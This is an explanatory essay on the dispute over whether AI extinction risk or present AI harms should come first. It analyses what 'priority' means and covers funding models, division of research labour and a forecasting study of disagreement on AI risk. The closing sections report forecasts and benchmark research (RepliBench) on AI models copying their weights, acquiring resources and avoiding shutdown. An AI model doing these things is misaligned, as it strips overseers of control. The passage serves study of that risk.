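# Extinction Risk and Present Harm: Whether Both Can Come First, and Whether AI Safety Questions Have a Correct Order

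## The two sides and the words they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, recognise faces, score job applicants and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. People who study the dangers of these systems disagree about which danger should come first. Some point to the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and others to the harm it already does through discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work. Both groups often speak as though putting one danger first means putting the other second, but this is not obvious. They may be making claims about different things, for example how bad an outcome would be and where the next grant should go, in which case both could be right. An underlying question is whether AI risks, and the research questions about them, have a correct order at all.

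### How the dispute formed

The split predates the chatbots that made it famous. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, described it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2016. Baum (2016) wrote that one group of experts thought superintelligent computers (machines smarter than humans) might be decades or centuries away but could do so much harm that people should act at once. Another group found this fear speculative and premature, and preferred to work on AI that existed or soon would. Baum (2018) named the two groups "futurists" and "presentists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate research communities in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, and argued that the separation was a mistake.

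*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the near-term community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics and the social study of technology. It traces the long-term community to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, and reports that many of its members came to AI because they wanted to prevent the destruction of humanity. The two communities often had little to do with each other, and their remarks were not always friendly. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collects some of them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the scholar Kate Crawford called such worries a distraction from real problems. Some writers on the long-term side held that their own problems dwarfed any near-term concern.

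The argument reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace it. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

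The letter's list of supporting research began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its authors replied on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They accused the letter's writers of serving longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time, and of ignoring what companies were doing to people now. They named worker exploitation, mass data theft, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

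The charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes a little too far. The letter raises the question of propaganda and calls for liability for harm that AI causes and for watermarks on synthetic media. *Stochastic Parrots* had also proposed watermarks, and its authors said they agreed with the letter on this point. The letter does not mention the workers or the data. So the two groups already shared some demands in 2023, and much of their disagreement was about which danger should frame those demands.

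On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter text, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not compare extinction with bias or fraud, and the Center added in the press release that it was crucial to deal with the harms people already feel.

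Critics still read it as a ranking. In June *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that it was absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. They also objected that *Nature* lacked the expertise to dismiss a danger that many leading scientists in the field took seriously. Both have held leading posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were hardly neutral, but their first point doesn't depend on their authority. That point leaves open whether attention to one risk takes effort away from the other.

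Not all the critics came from AI ethics. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* as AI researchers. They granted that a superintelligent AI could conceivably wipe out humanity, but thought it extremely unlikely. They wanted some research on the risk to continue, but denied that it was a global priority on par with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This claim is narrower than the one in the *Nature* title and easier to defend.

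The dispute resumed in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In posts quoted by the Hindustan Times in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that the posts had received more than 125 million views, and that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, after a longer period at OpenAI, and had left before any company stock vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

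Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours in *Two dire warnings* (2026). He found the posts disconcerting, and plausible as a first-hand account of how the companies think, but complained of "too little discussion of current harms". The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected outright the idea of extinction by 2030 and argued that a decade of such warnings had made the leading companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story on the public, and that the real counter-argument is about this framing and has little to do with probabilities. Ball drew on the linguist Emily Bender, another co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*.

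Marcus and Ball both criticize Coxon, but for different reasons. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but disputes what would follow and how soon. Ball disputes who gets to pose the question. Evidence about AI progress could change Marcus's mind about timing, but would do much less to answer Ball's objection.

### Extinction risk, existential risk and present harm

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Richards and colleagues have doubts about this risk, but they describe what one version would require. Machines would have to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping without human help. A superintelligent system that no longer depended on people could then treat them as a drain on resources and kill them. The researchers consider it more likely that a faulty AI in a nuclear strike system would kill millions, which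 would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk because it also includes permanent collapse and permanent loss of human control. A common definition, which the University of Washington quotes in *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently or drastically curtail its potential". For example, AI systems could come to run the armies, the courts and the food supply, with no human institution ever able to overrule them again. Billions of people might still live in tolerable comfort, but humanity would have lost control of its future, whether that happened in a week or gradually over many years.

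In their glossary, Bristow and colleagues note that researchers on one side use "existential risk" for human extinction, while researchers on the other also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a surveillance system while one calls it an existential threat to a minority and the other denies that it is an existential threat.

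*Present harm* is damage that AI systems already in use do to people now. An example from the DAIR reply is the post-traumatic stress that workers suffer while filtering the output of generative systems. The definition excludes harm that today's systems will do to people in thirty years, as well as the nuclear accident above. Many harms are therefore neither extinction risks nor present harms, and a researcher who spends a career on them belongs to neither side.

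"Extinction-risk side" and "present-harm side" are convenient names for the people who would put one or the other first. The older names are worse. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" can make people concerned with bias and inequality sound short-sighted, even though those problems will be around for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is a flattering name for those who adopt it. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. "Ethics" is also a poor name for just one side, because longtermism is itself an ethical position.

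### Four dimensions in "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone compared how five publications used the older names, "near-term" and "long-term", and concluded that the two words do not mark the ends of one scale. One of the five, a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today. It defines long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced, so an issue can meet both definitions or neither.

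Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* is whether the problem comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is how soon the effects on society occur, from immediately to far in the future. *Certainty* is how well people understand the problem and how much they have to speculate. *Extremity* is how large the harms are, and whether a researcher gives special weight to the very largest. The first two are competing interpretations of "term", while certainty and extremity look more like motives for choosing a topic. Those two motives conflict because the most extreme outcomes tend to be the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide.

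Three cases show how the dimensions can come together and come apart.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government tracks its critics with facial recognition | Current | Immediate | High | Serious for those it tracks, far short of everyone |
| A superintelligent system kills all humans | Much more advanced | Disputed: within a decade, much later or never | Low | The highest possible |
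| A simple crime-prediction program entrenches inequality | Current, even crude | Decades or generations | High for the first effects, low for the lasting ones | Large, short of extinction |

The first case is near-term on every reading. The third does not fit that pattern. Suppose a police force uses a program that predicts crime from past arrests. Officers patrol where the program sends them, make more arrests there, and add those arrests to the data for the next prediction. Residents with a record lose jobs and housing, and their children start out poorer. None of this requires an advance in AI, yet the consequences could outlast everyone who bought the program. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility of such lasting, irreversible injustice as an open question that researchers may neglect because it fits neither of the two usual labels. They do not try to establish how often it happens.

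The second case used to be the standard example of a long-term issue. It still fits that label on capabilities, certainty and extremity, but it fits less well on the timing of its impacts. Baum's futurists of 2016 could say "decades or centuries", while Coxon and Hubinger speak of ten years or less. Anyone who accepts the shorter dates regards extinction as a near-term problem and can put it first without appealing to the far future.

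Mixing the dimensions has led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was about how important the problem is and how much anyone can usefully do about it today, neither of which is settled by a survey about dates.

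Five publications are a small sample, and comparing their definitions cannot show how many researchers are confused by them. The authors also acknowledge that they had a stake in the result, because both worked mostly on the longer-term effects of nearer-term systems. Still, a few clear examples are enough to show that the labels are ambiguous.

### Views that fit neither side

Many researchers reject the idea of two camps. Bristow and colleagues call it a "false binary". They observe that people disagree about whether companies hold too much power, whether anyone can steer technology, and whether developers should release their models openly, and that the answers do not divide neatly into two groups. Security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries have concerns of their own. Brauner and Chan argued for discussing extinction and present harms together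 in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article from summer 2023. Bristow and colleagues still list real differences, above all over how likely AI is to escape human control, and over whether to protect the greatest number of people or those who bear the heaviest burdens.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, holds a mixed view of this kind. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that the organisation takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, including those of highly powerful systems. They accept that future people matter morally and are open to borrowing forecasting methods. But they refuse to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy, or to let calculations about the far future override the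 rights of people alive now. The organisation's own work focuses on the present. It develops methods for assessing the effect of AI on fundamental rights, tests how chatbots handle elections in Germany and Switzerland, and investigates data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI, and algorithmic discrimination.

The extinction-risk side might agree with some of this. Hardly anyone in the 2023 exchanges asked for AGI to be the sole focus, and the Center for AI Safety explicitly did not. The objection to letting the far future override present rights is stronger, because some longtermists do defend conclusions of that sort.

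AlgorithmWatch is also hard to place because its projects put it on the present-harm side, while its stated beliefs about risk put it somewhere in between. An organisation can believe that extinction is the graver danger and still work on discrimination for reasons unrelated to its moral views, such as its staff being good at that work or others already funding work on extinction risk. What people work on is therefore poor evidence of which risk they consider worse.

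## What it means to put one risk first

"X comes first" may mean that X is the larger problem, that the next dollar does the most good on X, that X has to be addressed earlier, that no one may ever trade X for Y, or that X is a particular person's job. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Five claims in one phrase

A claim about size compares two problems as wholes. Someone might claim that extinction would be worse than all the fraud and discrimination AI now causes, or that it is worse in expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. Neither claim determines what anyone should do. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, borrowed the methods of corporate risk managers, who separate rating a risk from deciding how to respond to it. Their sketch of a risk matrix puts runaway AI at low likelihood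 and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A company that has filled in such a matrix can still tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. It might rate extinction highest for impact and still tolerate the risk because it can't change the odds.

A claim about where the next dollar should go compares two uses of money, given what others already spend. Long before the AI dispute, health economists argued over whether to set priorities this way or by the size of the problem. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder, in *Priority setting in health care*, wanted priorities to depend on the marginal cost-effectiveness and equity of treatments, "not the size of the disease burden". Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *Burden of disease and priority setting*, added that ranking by burden would probably waste resources and distribute them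 unfairly. Yet in the scoping review *Prioritisation processes for programme implementation and evaluation in public health*, all eight studies that ranked diseases or risk factors used the burden of disease, and none used cost-effectiveness. Of the 24 that ranked programmes or policies, 20 considered the health effects of the programme itself. People seem to compare size when they rank problems, and effects when they rank things money can buy. Extinction and present harm are problems, so people who disagree about which comes first can easily end up arguing about which is larger.

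Coming first can also just mean coming earlier, as foundations come before a roof without being worth more.

The claim that no one may trade X for Y is much stronger. It rules out any loss on X, however large the gain on Y. Voorhoeve's *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* examines a Dutch advisory council's proposal that included both a rule of this kind and a milder one. The first ruled out public money for minor health burdens altogether, and the second weighed the remaining burdens by severity and cost. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* describes the milder kind of priority in Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where society will pay more for the same gain in health when the illness is more severe. A large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh severity. AlgorithmWatch's stand on the rights of people alive now is an outright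 bar, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

Finally, X may be somebody's job. A fire inspector puts fire first without believing that it kills more people than smoking does.

### When two claims contradict each other

Two claims of priority contradict each other only if they concern the same agent, the same resource, the same time and the same standard of value. Health planners already include some of these conditions in what they mean by priority. A definition quoted in *Priority-setting for achieving universal health coverage* ties priority to "a given point in time" and attributes the need for it to a shortage of resources. The table applies the conditions to claims that extinction risk comes first. The same pattern holds for claims that present harm comes first.

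| Claim | What contradicts it | What is compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk is the larger problem | Present harm is larger by the same standard | The next dollar does more good on present harm |
| The next dollar does most good on extinction risk | That same dollar does more good on present harm | Present harm is the larger problem |
| Extinction risk has to come earlier | Present harm has to come earlier in the same agent's plan | Present harm should get more money over the whole period |
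| No one may trade extinction risk for present harm | A large enough cut in present harm would justify a slightly higher risk of extinction | A grant against fraud would do more good |
| Extinction risk is this official's job | This official's job is present harm alone | Present harm is larger, and the next dollar does most good there |

The claim that extinction risk has to come earlier is compatible with spending more in total on present harm, but not with the advice to spend this year's money on present harm. The value of a dollar depends partly on whether it arrives in time, so a proper estimate of that value already includes the deadline.

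The bar on trading is stranger, because someone who holds it can admit that a grant against fraud would do more good and still refuse the grant if the money could lower extinction risk by any amount. Those two positions are consistent, but only one of them can decide how a given dollar is spent. As a spending rule, the bar would commit the whole budget to extinction risk, because there is nearly always something else to try that might lower it. The bar is more plausible as a limit on what anyone may do to others. Several limits of that sort can hold at once. For example, a state can refuse both to build machines it cannot control and to run police software that discriminates.

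In much of the 2023 dispute, the two sides did not strictly contradict each other. The extinction statement did not say who should act, with what resources, or when. Some replies did name a resource. Sætra and Danaher report the computer scientist Mark Riedl's objection that research funding and attention are limited, which turns a dispute about how important each risk is into one about how to divide funding and attention between them.

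Even "resources" is too broad a category. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) separates media attention, funding and talent. Krakovna saw little competition for talent, and described funding as two growing pools of money that hardly overlapped. But she would have been glad for the media to stop writing about superintelligence altogether and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. Although she advocated research on advanced AI, she put present harm first for media attention, but not for funding or talent. Her description of funding dates from 2018, but the distinction between these resources still holds.

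### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

For anyone with money or working years to give, the claim about the next dollar is usually the one that matters, but that dollar's effect is hard to estimate directly. People often break the estimate into three factors, an approach first proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The best-known numerical version is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

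*Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the problem, or some percentage of it. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar represents, so it falls as spending rises. Multiplied together, the middle units cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

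In an invented example, each percentage point of a problem solved is worth 10 units of good. Doubling the resources would solve 5% of the problem, or roughly 0.05 percentage points for each 1% increase in resources. Current spending is $20 million, so another $1 million is a 5% increase and would do 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units of good. If spending were already $200 million and the other two factors were unchanged, the same million would do a tenth as much good.

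80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. It treats a gap of four points, a factor of 100, as reasonable grounds for confidence, and a gap of three or fewer as a close call. The scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but the organisation doesn't believe the differences are that large.

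80,000 Hours puts risks from advanced AI at the top of its list of pressing problems. It describes the list as a guide to where one more person can do the most good, given how society already spends its effort, though the list is easy to misread as a ranking of problems by size or a plan for the world's workforce. By its count, fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI. It adds that the list would have to be totally different if everyone followed the advice. Critics are right that the world would fall apart if everyone worked on AI takeover, and 80,000 Hours makes the same point.

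### Why the less important problem can deserve the next dollar

Suppose a budget of 100 units is split between extinction-risk work and present-harm work. Spending x units on extinction risk produces a benefit of 60 ln x, and spending y units on present harm produces a benefit of 40 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of funds therefore adds a fixed benefit, about 41.6 for extinction risk and 27.7 for present harm. Extinction risk matters more in this example in the sense that any given percentage increase in its funding does 1.5 times as much good as the same percentage increase for present harm.

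One more unit yields roughly 60/x if spent on extinction risk and 40/y if spent on present harm. If the two yields differ, moving a unit from the use with the lower yield to the one with the higher yield raises the total. The best split therefore makes them equal, so 60/x = 40/y. Since x + y = 100, extinction risk gets 60 units and present harm gets 40.

| Split, extinction risk to present harm | Next unit on extinction risk | Next unit on present harm | Total benefit |
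|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 393.2 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 382.8 |
| 20 to 80 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 355.0 |

Extinction matters more in every row, with a weight of 60 against 40 for present harm. But when the money is split 80 to 20, the next unit should go to reducing present harm. When the split is 20 to 80, it should go to reducing extinction risk, where it does six times as much good. Two people who share every value in the example can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about where the money is going now, and they could settle that by checking the accounts.

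How much an agent controls also changes the advice, even if their view of which danger is worse stays the same. If the split between extinction risk and present harm starts at 80 to 20, a donor with one extra unit, or even 30, should give everything to present harm. After about 33 extra units, the split is 80 to 53 and present harm has its 40 percent share, so a donor should divide each further gift 60 to 40. Someone in charge of the original 100 units would have given most of them to extinction risk from the start.

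Work on extinction risk and work on present harm cannot both be getting less than their best share of a fixed budget. But each side may be comparing its funding with spending outside that budget, such as what companies spend on making AI more capable. In that case, both can be right that their work needs more.

The example reconciles people only if the weights they give extinction and present harm are roughly similar in size. Someone who gives extinction a million times the weight of present harm would leave about one ten-thousandth of a unit for present harm, and would not fund present harm next under any realistic split of the money.

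### What the framework assumes

The shape of the returns curves matters as much as the weights. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) show that low spending on a problem is a reason for more work on it only if returns diminish, as they do when people pick the easiest tasks first. If returns are logarithmic, tractability stays constant while neglectedness falls in proportion to the money spent. If returns are linear, the marginal worker achieves as much as the average one, and past spending is irrelevant. In the example, replacing the logarithms with linear returns, 60x and 40y, makes the best split 100 to 0, and replacing them with square roots makes it about 69 to 31.

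This also shows why dividing money among problems in proportion to their size is not always best. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed dividing medical research funds this way, setting tractability aside, so that a disease causing 10% of the suffering from all diseases would get 10% of the funds. A proportional split is best in the logarithmic example but not for the other curves. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, adds objections about cost and fairness. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's lost years of healthy life, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. The rule would fund the two groups almost equally, although a person with malaria typically loses far more healthy life than a person with a bad back. Wang still thinks the rule is a better starting point than the present distribution, in which diseases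 that make up 90% of the burden have received less than 10% of the research money.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay from the effective altruism community (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), criticizes the framework more directly. One objection is that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody has spent anything on, since any spending is then an infinite percentage increase. This flaw is real but small, because almost every problem gets some attention, and 80,000 Hours assumes at least $1 million in spending unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The essay also objects that anyone who knows the good done per dollar doesn't need the cancelling terms. That is true, but few people know that figure, and the three factors can be easier to estimate than the whole.

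A better objection concerns problems that yield nearly all their value at the end, as with a vaccine that protects nobody until it is finished. The essay suggests that safe AI may be like this, if any deviation from a perfect design could still be fatal. Diminishing returns are then of little use in guiding a donor, because someone has to finish the hard parts and every contribution up to that point counts equally. 80,000 Hours deals with this by treating a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain. That is reasonable, but the donor still has to guess how much an extra researcher raises the chance of finishing, and that guess can vary enormously.

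The framework's terms also cause trouble. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* reports that effective altruists use "neglectedness" to mean how much good an additional person would do. But the three factors together are supposed to produce that answer, so anyone who uses the word this way and then multiplies by scale counts scale twice. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a rough forum draft, replies that many criticisms apply only to the informal version of the framework. That may be true, but the informal version is the one people use in conversation.

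The way a problem is defined can change how it ranks. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. Present harm as a whole looks crowded if one counts every fraud squad, equality body and data-protection office, while bias in software that screens tenants may seem to get almost no attention. How neglected extinction risk looks depends heavily on whether one counts what AI companies spend on making their products follow instructions. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who work on a problem deliberately, and accounts for everyone else's work when it scores solvability. This is consistent, but it makes the result depend more on solvability, the factor that the organisation itself finds hardest to score.

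### Different people, different priorities

Problems also differ in who can help with them. 80,000 Hours holds that a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them, enough to outweigh most differences between problems. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* reverses the usual picture by starting with scientists who have fixed skills and look for problems that suit them.

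The best way to divide work within a group depends on comparative advantage, meaning what each person gives up by choosing one task over another. Suppose Ana could produce 10 units of good on extinction risk or 8 on present harm, and Ben could produce 6 or 2. Each does more good on extinction risk. But if the group needs one person on each problem, Ana should take present harm and Ben extinction risk, because together they then produce 14 units rather than the 12 they would produce if they swapped.

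People who hold an office have less choice about which risk to put first. A legislature that sets up a consumer regulator gives it legal powers, trained staff and a budget to act against fraud and unfair dealing. The regulator's head may privately think extinction is the greater danger. But if she moved her investigators to studying runaway AI, cheated customers would lose the body that exists to help them, and she would be making a decision that belongs to the legislature. A security institute with a mandate to test the most capable models for catastrophic misuse has a duty to put that risk first, and it can leave hiring software alone without judging that job applicants matter less. Both heads can be right to put their own risk first because their mandates differ.

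Holding a post with a limited remit does not fully excuse someone from dealing with risks outside it. Wang recounts a view, which Kitcher defended with James Flory, that medical researchers in rich countries have an obligation to shift their agenda towards the diseases of the poor. For an individual researcher, this can mean giving up work on arthritis to study infectious disease. Remits also leave gaps. Sætra and Danaher remark that making a risk someone else's problem is a nice option for corporations but not for society. If extinction, or discrimination by some new kind of software, lies outside every agency's remit, somebody has to change the remits.

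Researchers have another reason to spread out, which is that the most promising method may fail. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with a fable about chemists who all want to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray photographs give each chemist a better chance of finding it than building models does, so they all, being rational, use X-rays. They are "still working on the problem" because only building models would have worked.

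In one of Kitcher's versions, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited labour and k is how quickly it responds to extra workers. Each additional worker adds less than the one before. A community of N workers should divide them between a better method (p₁) and a worse one (p₂) whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Suppose p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.1. If twenty workers all choose the better method, they succeed about 52% of the time. If seven of them switch, the community's chance of success rises to about 59%. With only five workers, all of them should stay on the better method, so a small field may be right to concentrate even where a larger one should divide.

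Kitcher also found that chemists who care only about winning a prize will drift to the less crowded method, where they have fewer rivals, and under some conditions will come close to the ideal division. However, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of later research, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in models like Kitcher's leads to qualitatively different behaviour. The ideal division can be calculated without knowing the chemists' motives, but the result about prizes depends on them.

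A bigger obstacle to applying the fable here is that Kitcher's chemists share one goal, which a single success achieves, while work on extinction risk and work on discrimination have different goals. Success at one leaves the other undone. The fable therefore applies most directly within a field, for example to rival methods of keeping an AI system under human control, or of finding bias in one. The case for dividing effort between the two fields rests on diminishing returns.

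Kitcher's treatment of rival theories is closer to the AI dispute, because researchers disagree about whether an AI escaping human control is a real prospect. He imagines the old theory of combustion slipping from 51% probable to 49% at noon on 23 April 1787 and every chemist in Europe changing sides, which would be a bad way to run a research community. In his model, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the more likely and less likely theories, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its difficulties once enough people work on it. Having everyone on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and settling the matter with a divided workforce is worth less, u₂. Dividing the workforce is better when pu₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should divide at 55% to 45% but not at 90% to 10%. The argument therefore supports keeping some researchers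 on a minority view that is nearly as credible as its rival, but gives much less support to a long shot.

### A body that controls the whole budget

Kitcher asked his readers to imagine a philosopher-monarch who assigns every scientist to a task. A ministry that divides a national fund for AI research is in much the same position. It cannot leave the choice to comparative advantage or another agency's mandate, since it decides who gets the posts and the mandates. Even if it agrees that extinction matters more but that the next dollar should go to present harm, it must still decide how much to spend on present harm before stopping.

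Kitcher saw these choices as nested. A society first decides how much to spend on knowledge and how much on its other aims, then divides the knowledge budget among fields, and then divides each field's share among approaches. He could speak of a single best distribution because he assumed, for simplicity, that all the scientists wanted the same thing. If their goals differ, his definitions give a separate best distribution for each goal.

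Suppose the ministry has two advisers who accept the logarithmic curves but use different weights. One gives extinction risk 60 and present harm 40, the other gives them 30 and 70, and each wants the money split in proportion to their weights. If extinction risk now gets 80, both would move money to present harm, and if it gets 20, both would move money to extinction risk. They contradict each other only when extinction risk's share is between 30 and 60. They are then advising the same agent about the same money at the same time, so they cannot both be right about where the next unit does most good.

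## What the two sides disagree about

The ministry's two advisers give extinction risk different weights, perhaps because one thinks extinction is more likely than the other does. They may disagree about how AI would kill everyone and what would prevent it. Or they may agree on all of that and still differ on how much a small chance of everyone's death matters compared with the harm AI does to people today. Evidence about AI could settle a dispute about probabilities or mechanisms, but it would do much less to settle one about values.

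### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the source of their disagreement. The project used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents have to state each other's case fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

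Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting contests. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

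Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. It did not cover a permanent loss of control in which billions of people survive and the economy keeps working.

For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, most of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

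When the organisers asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched what the other group had said for itself, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the deadlock. The sceptics did leave out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Their own argument was that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Each group treated the outcome it expected as the default and thought the other outcome would take a long chain of unlikely steps.

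### A question with an answer due by 2030

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. The one that most reduced the disagreement between the groups concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%.

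Yet even this question would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues show this with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR announced such a finding, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael would come down to 19.4%, and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the original.

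Arithmetic explains part of this result. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% probability cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because their current estimate would then have to be higher. No single question could therefore have been expected to move such a person far. The organisers had chosen people whose estimates were this far apart, so they were unlikely to find a crux that closed much of the gap.

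Other answers are harder to explain by arithmetic. Two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%. Faster American economic growth, which often comes up in these debates, would not change the estimate of the median member of either group. The two groups also disagree about whom to trust. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

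The METR question stays open until the end of 2030, but there is already some evidence on it. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's systems, and keep running on other computers. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many components of self-replication and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

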